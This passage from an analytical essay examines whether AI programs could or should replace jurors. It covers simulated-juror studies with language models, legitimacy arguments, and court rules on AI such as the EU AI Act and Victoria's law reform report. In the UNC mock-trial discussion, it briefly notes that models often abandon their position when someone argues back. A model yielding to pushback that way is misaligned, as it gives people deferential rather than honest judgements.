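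The defendant's statement left 68 to 86 percent of verdicts unchanged, depending on the model. With 15 of the 20 models, it made verdicts slightly harsher on average, sometimes because the simulated juror treated remorse as an admission. Gemini 3 Flash became more lenient in 15 percent of its decisions and harsher in 5 percent, while Qwen3 became more lenient in 11 percent and harsher in 19 percent. Whether a defendant should speak would therefore depend partly on which model the court used.

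Wu compares the unchanged verdicts with a "famous rule" that about 80 percent of jurors make up their minds after the opening remarks, and cites *The American Jury* (1966) by Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel. Zeisel denied in *A Jury Hoax* (1988) that he and Kalven had found this.

The models were harsher when they played conservative jurors, and more lenient after a statement from a defendant whose background suited the juror's politics. Wu points out that studies of real jurors have found similar patterns. But each model was told that its role's background might affect its decision, so the result partly reflects that instruction.

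As a check, 12 Americans without legal training decided 25 of the cases. The statement left 70 percent of their verdicts unchanged, made 13 percent more lenient and made 17 percent harsher. These shares are well within the models' range. Nearly all the participants described themselves as moderates, so their verdicts could not confirm the findings about politics. Wu intends the method for rehearsing trials and does not propose to automate verdicts.

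### Twelve opinions and one verdict

Neither study let the jurors talk to one another. A survey can match the average opinion of the public, but a jury has to reach a verdict that all or nearly all of its members will accept.

Deliberation may change few verdicts. Kalven and Zeisel reconstructed the first votes of 225 juries and found that the initial majority prevailed in about nine cases out of ten, so anyone who could predict the first vote would usually know the verdict. In the remaining cases, however, deliberation may have decided the verdict, and nobody can identify those cases in advance.

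Discussion also depends on jurors noticing different things. Suppose one citizen in five would spot a weakness in a witness's identification. A randomly chosen jury of 12 has a 93 percent chance of including at least one such person (1 − 0.8¹²). If a model consistently misses the weakness, so will 12 copies of it. Using models from several companies would help only if they missed different things, and the Duke results suggest that their answers are often similar.

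Asking a model to play different people creates disagreement. In Wu's study, only three of the 500 cases produced the same answer across every model, juror and version. But the answers were the models' guesses at what a retired nurse or a shop owner would think. A real nurse might know from her work that the injury could not have happened as the witness described, and telling a model to "be a nurse" doesn't guarantee that its answer will reflect that knowledge.

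A mock trial at the University of North Carolina in October 2025 did include deliberation. Law professor Joseph Kennedy played the judge and based the trial on a juvenile case he had defended. Henry Justus, a fictional 17-year-old Black student, was on trial for robbery. Another student had demanded money from a 15-year-old white boy while Justus stood behind him with what the boy called a "menacing" stare. The dispute was over whether Justus shared the robber's intent.

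Law students argued both sides of the case. According to the UNC Hussman School of Journalism and Media, a university librarian transcribed the trial live and gave the text to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. UNC's *AI jury finds teen not guilty* (2025) reports that ChatGPT at first leaned towards conviction, Claude argued for acquittal and Grok was "torn". After several rounds ChatGPT changed its position, and all three acquitted.

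In the real case, a judge convicted the boy without a jury, because North Carolina does not give juveniles jury trials, and an appeal court upheld the conviction. UNC contrasts the models' acquittal with "consistent human convictions", but there was only one conviction. An appeal court normally decides whether the evidence was enough to support a conviction rather than retrying the case, so its ruling does not show that its judges would have convicted.

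One trial is also not enough to establish why ChatGPT changed its position. Claude's argument may have been better, or ChatGPT may have changed its position because models often do when someone argues back, as Suttle and Lillis found. The prosecution's case was that Justus's physical presence was itself a threat, which the three programs could not assess from a transcript.

### What does a jury add besides accuracy?

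Kennedy built the exercise around four values: accuracy, freedom from bias, efficiency and legitimacy. Most arguments for keeping juries concern legitimacy, and they would apply even if a program made fewer mistakes than a jury.

One argument for keeping juries is that they limit the power of the state. In *Duncan v. Louisiana* (1968), the US Supreme Court held that states must offer juries for serious crimes. Louisiana had refused a jury to Gary Duncan, a Black 19-year-old who faced up to two years in prison for allegedly slapping a white boy on the elbow, and a judge had convicted him of battery. The Court described the jury as a protection against overzealous prosecutors and against a "compliant, biased, or eccentric judge".

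Jurors can provide this protection because officials do not employ them and cannot know in advance who they will be. A program would lack both features unless a legislature added them. An independent body could choose the program, and a court could draw one at random for each trial. But prosecutors could still test a case on the same programs beforehand, which they cannot do with the actual jurors. They could buy the programs, run the case hundreds of times with different wording, and bring charges only once they knew which wording worked.

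Jurors can also acquit a defendant when they think the charge is proved but conviction would be unjust, which is called jury nullification. In 1670 English judges lost the power to punish jurors for their verdicts, after a court had fined jurors who refused to convict two Quaker preachers. In 1985 a jury acquitted Clive Ponting, a civil servant who had leaked documents about the sinking of an Argentine warship, although the judge's directions left him almost no defence. The power has also been abused in the United States. In 1955 an all-white jury in Mississippi acquitted the two men who murdered Emmett Till, a 14-year-old Black boy, and both later admitted the killing to a magazine.

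American judges normally refuse to tell jurors that they have this power, but a program may never acquit against the law unless someone tells it that it can. If someone specifies when it can, the exception becomes a rule written in advance. Such a rule might prevent another Till verdict, but it would not help a defendant whose prosecution was unjust in a way that its writer had not foreseen or did not oppose. According to the UNC School of Law, the law professor Eisha Jain doubted at the UNC panel that a program would ever ask why something was a criminal case at all.

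A jury's acquittal is also nearly always final. A legislature could make a program's first answer final too, but this would seem more arbitrary if running the program again on the same case file could produce a conviction. A second jury might also disagree with the first, but convening one to find out is much harder than rerunning a program.

Juries also apply their community's standards to words such as "reasonable" and "dishonest". Eugene Stratton Horres Jr., a retired trial lawyer, told the ABA Journal that AI lacks such standards. The Duke study suggests that a model can approximate them on average. Abiri (2024), in *Public Constitutional AI*, objects instead that AI does not belong to any political community whose shared life could give its decisions authority. He proposes that the public help write the principles on which developers train their models. This would give citizens a say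 in the general rules, but not in what they mean for a particular defendant.

Sonali Chakravarti, who studies juries at Wesleyan University, argues that jurors should feel the weight of possibly punishing an innocent person, and that wrestling with doubt is part of judgement. She draws on James Whitman's *The Origins of Reasonable Doubt* (2008), which traces the reasonable doubt standard to medieval Christians who feared for their own souls if they condemned someone wrongly. Unanimity gave such jurors what Whitman calls "moral comfort", because they shared the responsibility.

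This history supports Chakravarti only in part. Sharing responsibility may make it easier to convict, since no juror has to feel that the decision was theirs. A program would relieve people of responsibility much more, because every official involved could say that the software had decided. That is a good reason to worry about letting software decide verdicts, but it does not prove that anxious jurors decide better. Chakravarti also claims that AI cannot weigh outcomes in the light of experience or ideals, which depends on what counts as weighing. Matthew Kotzen, a philosopher on the UNC panel, said that whether models have anything like belief or understanding is "dramatically unsettled". English judges tell jurors to convict only if they are "sure", and a program that has no beliefs cannot be sure, even if it outputs the word.

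### Should those who judge be open to judgement themselves?

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, offer an argument that would survive even if machines outperformed people on every measure. They call it role-reversibility. It has three premises:

- In a democracy, people who judge others should be liable to the same kind of judgement.
- A juror could one day be a defendant.
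- A program could not.

Some writers argue that a program should not decide verdicts, however accurate it is, until programs can also be defendants.

The third premise holds for now, because no state can imprison a program. The second is only roughly true. American juries exclude non-citizens, and many states exclude people with felony convictions, though both groups can stand trial. A wealthy retired woman on a jury is very unlikely to be charged with street robbery.

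The argument depends mostly on its first premise. One reason to accept it is that people who could end up in the dock may judge more carefully and mercifully. On that reasoning, though, liability to judgement is only a means to an end. *On Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* (2023) makes this point and argues that AI judges might achieve the same ends in other ways. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, reject the view that only results matter. They present their reason as a matter of principle and declare in their subtitle that mercy cannot be automated.

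Most people would object to a trial before aristocrats who were exempt from the criminal law, even if the aristocrats judged wisely, and this makes the principle of role-reversibility plausible. But the objection is to some people standing above others, and a program has no rank or privileges. Its makers and the legislators who adopt it remain subject to the law, and every citizen could face the same program. A defender of role-reversibility can answer that adopting a general rule is different from looking at one person and deciding to condemn him. This answer is persuasive where the verdict calls for mercy or moral judgement, but less persuasive where the only question is whether the defendant was in the shop at nine o'clock. It also does not rule out software that helps jurors, who would still cast the votes and be subject to the criminal law.

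Many governments now endorse some right to a human decision. *The right to human decision*, a 2026 paper, lists Canada, China, the European Union and the United States among them, and describes the usual version of this right as review by a person with final authority. A judge who approved a program's verdict would satisfy this, so the right does little to protect juries in particular.

Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, notes that European data protection law has adopted a right to a human decision and that American criminal law is moving towards one. According to The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, he finds each possible justification for the right inadequate and would rather insist on better decisions, whether people or machines make them.

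His test is hard to apply to verdicts because nobody has a reliable list of who was guilty. Researchers can check whether a released defendant missed court, but after a trial they usually know only what the jury decided. Samuel Gross and colleagues estimated in 2014 that at least 4 percent of people sentenced to death in the United States are innocent, but no comparable figure exists for most crimes. A program trained on past verdicts would learn to reproduce the juries' mistakes, and its developer could still report high accuracy by testing it against other verdicts.

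### How well do real juries do?

Even so, there is evidence that juries have serious weaknesses. In *Are Juries Fair?* (2010), Cheryl Thomas showed a simulated assault trial to nearly 800 jurors at English courts. More than half found the judge's directions easy to understand, but only 31 percent fully understood them in the legal terms the judge had used. The share rose to 48 percent when jurors also received a written summary. Written summaries can therefore improve understanding without AI, though about half of the jurors who received one still did not fully understand the directions.

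Race can affect verdicts too. Shamena Anwar, Patrick Bayer and Randi Hjalmarsson (2012) examined more than 700 felony trials in two Florida counties. When the jury pool was entirely white, juries convicted Black defendants 16 percentage points more often than white ones. The gap disappeared when the pool included at least one Black person. Courts drew the pools more or less at random, so differences between the cases are unlikely to explain the change. Verdicts look more even in England, where Thomas found conviction rates of 63 percent for white and Asian defendants and 67 percent for Black defendants across all Crown Court jury verdicts from 2006 to 2008. Those figures don't include a similar random comparison, so they can't show whether the four-point gap was unfair.

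In a study of 3,576 American jury trials, Kalven and Zeisel asked the judge to record how he would have decided alone. Judge and jury agreed in 78 percent of cases. In 19 percent the jury acquitted and the judge would have convicted, while the reverse happened in only 3 percent. This level of agreement makes it unlikely that jurors decide at random, though it does not prove that either judge or jury was right. Kalven and Zeisel thought that jurors' sympathies mattered mainly when the evidence was close, and that jurors rarely defied the law outright. A program that ignored sympathy might therefore convict more people in those close cases.

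Juries also take time. In his 2025 review of the English criminal courts, Brian Leveson assumed that trials without a jury would be at least 20 percent shorter. AI jurors would not necessarily save the same amount of time, because lawyers would still have to question the witnesses, as the students did at UNC. Giving the program only the written file would save much more time, but it would mean abandoning the trial.

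### What could a program offer that a jury cannot?

According to Buckland, proponents of AI judges expect faster, cheaper and more standardised decisions from software that does not need rest. The same hopes apply to replacing jurors, but a better reason to consider a program is that researchers can run it on the same case as often as they like, whereas a jury hears a case once, deliberates in secret and then disbands.

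Suppose researchers give a program the same robbery file 2,000 times and change only the defendant's race. It convicts in 520 of 1,000 runs when he is Black and in 470 when he is white. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 3 percent of the time. Anwar and colleagues needed a decade of trials to detect a similar problem, and they could not say which verdicts it had affected. A developer might correct the program before any court used it, and the correction would apply in every courtroom, whereas each new jury has to learn its directions from the beginning. The program could also answer questions about each witness, and the court would have a full record of its answers.

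If juries often misunderstand the law and sometimes discriminate, refusing to consider a system with these advantages could leave innocent people in prison. Anyone who defends juries because they are human has to explain why those people should accept their imprisonment.

A partial reply is that an audit finds only the faults that someone thinks to test for. The researchers above would miss unfairness to people who stammer. A fault in a program also affects every trial until someone notices it, whereas a jury's unusual prejudice affects only one. Developers replace their models frequently, so an audit of last year's version may not apply to the current one.

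A program that convicts in about half of its runs, as in this example, has shown that the case is doubtful. If the court ran it only once, the defendant might go to prison without anyone learning this. If the court ran it many times, someone would have to choose how many convictions are enough. English and American judges generally refuse to express reasonable doubt as a percentage, but a program that calculated guilt would need a cut-off. In *Mercy*, a 2026 film that Chakravarti discusses, an artificial judge frees a defendant who gets his guilt score down to 92 percent. Even if such scores were perfectly accurate, eight out of every 100 people convicted at 92 percent would be innocent.

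A court could use programs for testing without replacing the jury or giving a program a vote. It could test its standard jury directions on models and volunteers to find confusing wording, or use simulated jurors to look for misleading ways of presenting evidence.

### Is a machine more opaque than a jury?

A common objection to complex programs, that nobody can see how they reached their answers, would also rule out juries. A jury returns a general verdict without giving reasons, and courts protect its deliberations from almost all inquiry. American courts make an exception when a juror clearly relied on racial stereotypes, but they usually learn of it only if another juror speaks up.

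The European Court of Human Rights considered this kind of secrecy in *Taxquet v. Belgium* (2010). A Belgian jury had convicted Richard Taxquet of murdering a former government minister. The jury answered 32 questions about eight defendants with only a yes or no, and just four of the questions concerned him. The court held that a jury does not have to give reasons, but that the procedure must allow the accused and the public to understand the verdict, for example through the judge's directions, precise questions to the jury and any right of appeal. Taxquet won because the questions were too vague to show why the jury had convicted him, and he could appeal only on points of law. In 2011 the court rejected a complaint about Scotland's unreasoned verdicts because the lawyers' speeches and the judge's directions had made the issues clear enough.

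A program could meet some of these safeguards more easily than others.

| Safeguard | With a jury | With a program |
|---|---|---|
| Directions in open court | The judge explains the law in front of the defendant | The judge could do the same, but the developer's own instructions and training would also shape the answer |
| Precise questions | Courts can ask for answers on each disputed point | It could answer far more questions and add reasons, which may not be the real ones |
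| Appeal | Judges look for legal errors, and can sometimes consider new evidence | Judges could also rerun the case, but the same fault might return |

A program looks best in the second row, but its output is also easiest to misread there. The mismatches Suttle and Lillis noticed between reasons and ruling were obvious, but most would be harder to spot, because a model can write a persuasive explanation for almost any verdict. An appeal court would do better to change one piece of evidence at a time and rerun the case than to rely on the explanation. If removing the only eyewitness's testimony did not change the verdict, the judges would have good reason to doubt an explanation that relied on it.

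Abiri distinguishes between the opacity of a single decision and the opacity of a whole system. A jury's verdict is opaque, but the jury system is much less so. Any citizen can understand how a court draws 12 people at random, what they hear and how many must agree, while few could understand how a company trained a language model, even if it published everything.

Jurors deliberate in private so that neither the government nor the defendant's friends can punish them for their votes. A program does not need this protection, so secrecy about its training would mainly protect the company that sold it. A court that adopted a program could demand its instructions, its test results and a fixed version for the defence to examine. Courts do not always insist on this. Loomis, for example, could not see the formula behind his score. If an appeal court overturned a program's verdict because of a fault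 in the model, it would also have to reopen every other case the model had decided.

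## Do the rules for AI in courts protect juries?

Governments, courts and international bodies have issued many rules on AI in court, and most of them forbid software from replacing a judge. Juries get far less attention. A rule requiring a human judge to decide would prevent a court from letting software convict someone, but a government could still move the trial from a jury to a judge. Such a rule also doesn't cover how jurors may use AI or how courts may use AI on jurors.

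### Whom the rules name as the decision-maker

The EU AI Act of 2024 is binding law, but most other texts on AI in courts are advisory. The Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice (CEPEJ) adopted an ethical charter on AI in 2018. The judiciary of England and Wales updated its guidance for judges in April 2025, and UNESCO revised its draft guidelines for courts that May. In July 2025, the US federal courts adopted interim guidance, and Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN's Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, covered AI in report A/80/169. *Judicial officer guidelines to support the safe use of AI*, a chapter of the Victorian Law Reform Commission's report *Artificial Intelligence in Victoria's Courts and Tribunals* (2026), compares many such texts. The Commission's inquiry also received evidence about juries.

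| Text | Addressed to | What it reserves or protects | Whom it names as deciding |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Suppliers of AI systems, and organisations that use them, including courts | Final decisions in court | A human, without specifying who |
| UN Special Rapporteur | States and judiciaries | Trial by an independent tribunal | A human judge |
| UNESCO draft | Courts and individual members of the judiciary | Responsibility for AI output, and the parties' chance to contest a decision | The judge |
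| CEPEJ charter | Bodies that design or use AI tools for courts | Judges' freedom to depart from the pattern of past rulings | The judge |
| England and Wales | Judicial office holders and their staff | Personal responsibility for material produced in their name | The judge or magistrate |
| US federal courts | Judges and court staff | Core judicial functions, including deciding cases | The judge |
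| Victorian Law Reform Commission | The state government, courts and legal bodies | Judicial decision-making | A "judicial officer" |

The EU Act leaves the most room for a jury, because Recital 61, which explains the rules for courts, requires the final decision to remain "a human-driven activity" without specifying who must make it. The rule itself, in point 8 of Annex III, covers software that helps a "judicial authority" to research and interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to the facts. The Act classes this software as high-risk, so suppliers must test and document it, and courts that use it must have trained people oversee it. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment in July postponed them to 2 December 2027.

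Neither provision mentions juries or lay judges. German lay judges are members of the court, so software for the whole panel would clearly serve a judicial authority. It is less clear that a Belgian or Irish jury counts as one.

Article 86 creates a similar difficulty. If an organisation uses the output of a high-risk system to make a decision about someone, the article lets that person ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A judge who writes reasons can explain both. If a jury returned only "guilty", the court could describe the software but not what the jurors thought of it. A juror who privately asked a chatbot about the case might fall outside the Act, because its duties do not cover people who use AI for personal, non-professional activities.

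Small differences in wording also matter in the guidance for judges. The Vatican's rules allow only the magistrate to assess facts and evidence. That suits a court without juries, but in a jury trial the jurors decide the facts, so a common-law court that copied this rule would, read literally, bar them from doing so. In November 2024, the Chief Justice of New South Wales barred judges from using generative AI to write their reasons for judgment or to analyse evidence in preparation for those reasons. Since a jury gives no reasons, the wording of this ban does not cover a judge who uses AI to prepare a summary of the evidence for the jurors.

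In England, official guidance on AI is given to judicial office holders, whether or not they are legal professionals. This includes magistrates, most of whom have no legal qualification. A shop manager who sits as a magistrate therefore gets the guidance, but if she serves on a jury the following month, she holds no office and depends on what the judge tells her in court. The complaint that the rules cover professionals and leave out citizens is therefore slightly wrong about England.

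### What Juries Victoria told the inquiry

The people who run Victoria's jury system have described in writing how AI might affect it. In May 2024, the state's attorney-general asked the Victorian Law Reform Commission to recommend principles and reforms for AI in courts and tribunals. The Commission published a consultation paper that October and received 29 submissions.

In Juries Victoria's *Submission to the VLRC* (2024), the Juries Commissioner, Paul Dore, acknowledged that the consultation had not specifically included juries. He therefore left several questions unanswered and offered his ideas for discussion, without committing his office to any of them.

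Most decisions about who serves on a jury happen before anyone enters a courtroom. In the year to June 2024, Juries Victoria sent notices to more than 340,000 people drawn at random from the electoral roll. It issued 107,000 summonses, and almost 21,000 people attended. About 6,300 people, fewer than two in every 100 drawn, served on 530 juries. Staff read the questionnaires and decided who was ineligible and who had a good reason to be excused.

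Dore suggested that software trained on past decisions could recommend an outcome in each case. An employee could override it, but doing so could alert a manager, and the system could report employees who did so often. Chinese courts' deviation warnings put similar pressure on judges. Alternatively, the software could act on its own conclusions and pass only sensitive cases, such as those about disability, to a manager. Dore thought this would be accurate for most decisions because most of the legal categories are close to yes-or-no questions.

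Excuses are less clear-cut, and small errors could change who sits. Suppose a group makes up 10 percent of the people drawn, and the software excuses 30 percent of that group but 20 percent of everyone else, perhaps because it has learned to accept certain kinds of work or family duties too readily. The group's share of the remaining pool would be:

(0.10 × 0.70) / (0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90 × 0.80) = 8.9 percent

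If courts then drew juries of 12 at random from that pool, 33 in every 100 would have no member of the group, compared with 28 if the group had kept its 10 percent share. Neither the jurors on those five extra juries nor the defendants would notice anything wrong. Existing staff may make the same mistake, and software would at least make it easier to count. But Juries Victoria would have to look for it, because people who are glad to be excused have no reason to complain.

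Forecasting is a less worrying use of AI. Juries Victoria has to estimate how many people to call, and a program could improve the estimate by predicting which trials will settle or start late. A bad forecast would waste people's time or leave a court short of jurors. Victorian criminal trials can start with as many as 15 jurors and continue with as few as 10, and judges now rely largely on their own experience to decide how many extra jurors to choose for a long trial. Dore also proposed a program to advise them, based on factors such as the nature of the evidence and seasonal rates of illness.

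Dore also raised the possibility of predicting misconduct, such as jurors revealing their deliberations or making their own enquiries. The program would estimate the chance of misconduct in a particular trial so that the judge could take precautions. It would have little training data, because courts know only about the misconduct that someone reports. If jurors in drug trials happened to report one another more often, the program would rate drug trials as risky even if jurors elsewhere behaved worse. This error would do little harm if it led only to a firmer warning. Dore did not suggest scoring individual jurors and removing those with high scores, but the error would do much more harm if a court did so, because the software would then be choosing the jury.

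### Help that could change the evidence

Some of Dore's proposals would help jurors directly but could also affect what they know about the case. The Coroners Court of Victoria is testing software that removes distressing images from its files or replaces them with written descriptions. The consultation paper discussed this kind of protection for judges, court staff and other professionals. Dore pointed out that jurors would benefit too, and they have a strong claim to it because they usually have less preparation and support than anyone else in the courtroom.

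Court staff can often do their jobs without seeing a photograph of a wound, but a juror may need to see it to decide whether the victim could have fallen on the knife. If she reads only the software's description, her judgement depends partly on which details it includes. Someone would have to decide which images matter, with both sides present, before the jury heard the case.

Translation raises the same problem. Dore thought that software might eventually allow people who do not speak enough English to serve on juries. This would make juries more representative, and software might cost less than interpreters. Interpreters also face an old common-law rule against a thirteenth person in the jury room. But the Commission's *Opportunities and risks of AI* reports that people who work with migrants told the inquiry that translation tools miss everyday speech and cultural differences. It also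 reports that a community organisation that tried one tool for legal information sessions found it less reliable in languages such as Urdu. A juror who heard both the witnesses and her fellow jurors through such a tool would have no independent way to notice its mistakes.

### What the final report recommended

The Commission's report reached the Victorian parliament on 3 February 2026. It repeated several of Dore's suggestions as opportunities, including captions, translation and protection from distressing evidence, and listed a better "user experience" of the jury system as a possible benefit. Its account of how trials end also said that juries decide verdicts. But none of its 30 recommendations mentions juries or jurors.

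The report's definitions explain part of this. Its *Introduction* defines "judicial officer" as a judge, an associate judge, a magistrate, a coroner or a judicial registrar. The *Executive summary* divides everyone else whose use of AI the report considers into tribunal members, court staff and court users, who include lawyers, people representing themselves and witnesses. The list of court users is open-ended, so jurors could count as court users. But the duties recommended for court users would not suit jurors, because those duties mostly concern checking submissions, references and witness statements.

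The Commission's central recommendation is that guidelines prohibit judicial officers from using AI to make decisions. They could still use it for support, such as research or a chronology, as long as they considered the evidence and formulated their reasons themselves. Everyone the Commission consulted on this point supported a prohibition.

Judges must give reasons for their decisions, which makes them concentrate on the issues and shows the parties whether the judge understood their case. The Supreme Court of Victoria relied on this duty when it opposed requiring judges to disclose AI that merely supported them. Its representatives told the Commission that a judge's reasons stand on their own and that an appeal can correct any error in them. A jury's verdict comes without reasons that could be checked in this way, so the case for explicit rules is stronger for jurors than for judges.

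The Commission's other arguments apply to jurors at least as well as to judges. It reasoned that AI cannot exercise moral judgement, draw on human experience or respond to changing social values. Those abilities are among the main reasons for asking citizens to decide verdicts. Leaving jurors out of the central prohibition therefore doesn't follow from the Commission's reasoning, and including them would have been consistent with the rest of the report.

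Victorian courts have since acted on the report. Hall & Wilcox's *Supreme Court of Victoria issues AI guidelines for court users*, a law firm's note, describes new guidelines for court users and judicial officers. Another note, Hall & Wilcox's *County Court of Victoria issues guidance on the use of AI*, dates the Supreme Court's guidance to May 2026 and reports that the County Court later published one document for court users and another for judicial officers. Nearly all the state's jury trials take place in these two courts, but jurors are not clearly either court users or judicial officers.

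### Jurors have duties, but little help in meeting them

After a lawyer in Victoria gave a court inaccurate citations generated by AI, the profession's regulator changed the terms of his licence so that he could no longer run his own practice. Nobody can discipline a juror in this way, but Victoria's Juries Act, like English law, makes it an offence for jurors to make their own enquiries about a trial.

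Jurors therefore face penalties without much of the help that professionals get. The Commission recommended ongoing AI training for judges, training for court staff whenever a new tool arrives, and education for lawyers. It also recommended helping the public use court systems and providing awareness resources for people from diverse backgrounds. A juror who has used an AI search engine every day for two years may need more explanation than a judge does, but may have only a few minutes to receive it.

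Publishing a guideline for jurors would do little by itself. Hall & Wilcox note that fewer than a third of the Victorian lawyers surveyed had read the Supreme Court's 2024 guidelines, even though these concerned their own work. Someone who serves on one jury in her life is even less likely to look for such a document, so the judge has to tell her what it says.

Judges also need rules about what they give to jurors. English judges normally sum up the evidence before a jury deliberates. Suppose a judge uses AI to condense four weeks of testimony, and the program leaves out a witness's admission that the street was dark. Under the guidance, the judge is responsible for the summary. But judges do not generally have to describe the research or preparatory work behind a judgment, and a summing-up is not even a judgment. The lawyers would hear the summary in open court and could correct it, which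 makes it less dangerous than a private one, but they would probably listen more carefully if they knew the judge had used AI to prepare it.

### A human judge is not a jury

Satterthwaite wrote that the right to an independent and impartial tribunal "requires access to a human judge". That right comes from international human rights law, which does not guarantee a jury. The European Court of Human Rights confirmed in *Taxquet* that countries may choose whether to have juries. A defendant can therefore lose a jury while keeping the right to a human judge.

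In July 2025 Brian Leveson's review recommended that a judge and two magistrates should hear many middle-ranking Crown Court cases in England and Wales without a jury. David Lammy, as Justice Secretary, went further that December and proposed that a judge should sit alone when the likely sentence was three years or less. Either arrangement, or even abolishing juries entirely, would have satisfied every rule in the table above, because people would still have decided every case.

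Ministers have since abandoned most of the plan, but a bill still before Parliament would let judges try long and technical fraud cases alone. Parliament passed a similar measure in 2003, which would have allowed some serious fraud trials without a jury, but it never came into force and Parliament repealed it in 2012.

Moving fraud verdicts from juries to judges would give AI more opportunity to influence them without any breach of the rules on AI, an effect that critics of the proposal may overlook. A juror in a fraud trial commits a crime if she asks a chatbot to explain the accounts. A judge trying the same case alone could use the judiciary's private version of Copilot to summarise the documents, which the guidance treats as a potentially useful task. Fraud files can run to many thousands of pages, so the temptation to rely on a summary would be strong.

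In return, a judge sitting alone would have to give the defendant reasons. These might show that the summary had misstated a payment, though probably not that it had omitted one. Judges can also try fraud cases without software, and ministers proposed judge-only trials to reduce delay. The risk of a faulty summary is therefore a reason for rules on how the judge prepares, but not a decisive reason to keep juries.

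The other surviving change would stop defendants from insisting on a jury for relatively minor charges, so the likely sentence could determine who gets a jury. A program that predicts sentences, like the prototype in Papua New Guinea, would then influence the choice between a jury and magistrates. No English court appears to use a program this way, but a ban on delegating decisions would still allow magistrates to consult one.

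Other laws have to protect the jury itself. The US Constitution guarantees juries in serious criminal cases, and Australia's requires them for serious federal crimes prosecuted on indictment. The man in the robbery case could rely on the US guarantee if he were tried in America. In England he would depend on an ordinary statute, which Parliament can change by a simple majority.

### Who speaks for jurors when courts choose software?

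Satterthwaite recommended that judges decide whether their courts adopt AI tools. This would protect courts from a government that might choose software that serves its own interests. It also means judges would choose the tools that jurors use, or that staff use on jurors.

In Victoria, the Commission wants the Courts Council to set up a technology committee with a range of expertise. The Council consists of the heads of the courts and the state's main tribunal, plus one non-judicial member. The head of each court would also appoint a judicial officer to lead on innovation. The tribunal already has an AI committee of members and staff, according to the Commission's *Governance to support AI innovation*. The new technology committee could include a former juror, but the recommendation does not require it.

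The Commission also recommended consulting people whom a tool is likely to affect. That should include jurors, but they are unusually hard to consult because future jurors have not yet been chosen and current ones serve only briefly. During the inquiry, 15 community legal centres attended a workshop and spoke for people who cannot afford a lawyer. Courts, prosecutors, professional bodies and technology companies also took part. The Commission does not mention current or former jurors in its account of whom it consulted.

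The Juries Commissioner, Dore, is the closest thing jurors have to a representative, and without him the inquiry might have heard nothing about juror trauma or deafness. But he also runs an office that has to process hundreds of thousands of questionnaires a year. A chatbot that saved his staff time might irritate the people who had to answer it, and Dore worried that an informal one could make jury service seem less important. Former jurors could comment on such things without revealing anything about their deliberations.

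### How much does the omission matter?

There are good reasons for some of these texts to leave juries out. UNESCO and the UN write for countries with very different courts, many without juries, so they could hardly require juries everywhere. They could still include a sentence for countries where citizens help to decide cases, such as Germany and Japan. It could give lay judges access to any AI summary that a professional judge has read, so that the lay judges do not defer to a program without realising it.

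Hong Kong's guidelines are written for judges, so they can reasonably leave out instructions for jurors. The same omission is harder to defend in the Victorian report, because the Commission considered judges, staff, lawyers, litigants, witnesses and experts. Readers may assume that a report covering nearly everyone else in the courtroom also covers jurors.

Existing jury law bans outside research, which covers the most obvious danger, a juror asking a chatbot for an answer. But the ban does not settle what happens when the court itself supplies software, for example to show captions on a tablet or describe a photograph. It also does not cover software that excuses people before they become jurors.

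A rule can protect juries without mentioning them. Victorian law, for example, already excludes evidence that uses a score for a child's risk of reoffending, which limits what reaches the fact-finder, whether or not that is a jury. The Commission recommended that an expert group monitor whether the state's evidence law is adequate for AI, and any resulting reform could also help jurors.

The Commission's general safeguards might also cover software that selects jurors. They include notifying people when AI materially influences a decision that significantly affects their rights, and having a person oversee such decisions. It is unclear whether refusing to excuse someone from jury service affects their rights significantly enough to qualify. According to the Commission's *Principles to guide the safe use of AI in courts and tribunals*, the Supreme Court distinguishes between running a court,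 work connected to judging, and judging itself, and says the principles may apply differently to each. Excusing jurors seems administrative, but it affects who decides the verdict, so the courts should decide how to treat it before they buy any software for it.

The serious omissions, then, concern tools courts give jurors, material judges prepare for them, and software that helps choose them. It matters less that a guideline for judges lacks a reminder about chatbots. Omitting juries from a right to a human judge matters only if people mistake that right for a guarantee of jury trial.

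### What a clause on juries would need to cover

A country with juries could fill most of these gaps on a single page. In plain words, the clause might read:

1. Only the jurors decide the verdict. Nobody may give them a program's opinion of what it should be.
2. Jurors must not ask an AI program about the case, the people in it or the law. The judge tells them this at the start, mentions chatbots and the AI answers in search engines, explains why and tells them how to report a problem.
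3. The court may give jurors captions, translations or other AI tools only after the judge has heard both sides. The court keeps a record of what the tools produced in the courtroom, but not of the jurors' private discussions.
4. A judge who uses AI to prepare directions or a summary of the evidence checks the text against the record. She tells both sides that she used AI and shows them the text before the jurors hear it.
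5. The court draws jurors at random. If software has decided that someone may not serve or must serve, that person can ask a member of staff to decide again. The court publishes how the software affects different groups.
6. Nobody removes a juror because a program predicts misconduct.
7. Former jurors help to choose and test these tools.
8. A rule that a human must decide does not allow a court to replace a jury with a judge.

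The fourth item would meet the most resistance, because judges in England, New Zealand and Victoria have generally not had to disclose that they use AI to support their work. It is narrower than a general duty of disclosure, since it applies only when the text goes to people who cannot check it themselves. The judge would have to show the lawyers a page or two that she was about to read aloud anyway.

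The third item involves a compromise over privacy. A translation tool would be most likely to cause harm during jury deliberation, where a mistranslated remark could change a vote, but a transcript kept to check for errors would let outsiders discover who had argued for what. A court could instead test the tool beforehand on invented discussions in the same language, and keep a human interpreter on call for any juror who asked. If the tool failed, the court should use the interpreter from the start.

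The eighth item would bind courts but not legislators, so Parliament could still pass the English fraud proposal. A defendant who lost a jury trial that way would have to rely on the judge's reasons and an appeal.

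## Who answers for a wrong decision when AI helped to make it?

Accountability is a duty to explain a decision to someone who can correct it or impose consequences. Courts enforced this duty long before they used software, and most of their methods start by identifying the person who made the decision. That becomes difficult when a clerk used a chatbot to draft the decision, or when a judge relied on a score that nobody at the court could recalculate.

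### The usual routes and what they take for granted

A defendant who thinks a judge made a mistake can usually appeal. The appeal judges work from the judge's reasons and the record of the hearing, so they can correct only mistakes that appear there. On bail and sentence they also give the trial judge some leeway, partly because she heard both sides and weighed the matter herself. If she took her view of the case from an AI summary, she deserves less leeway, but the appeal judges may never learn that she did so.

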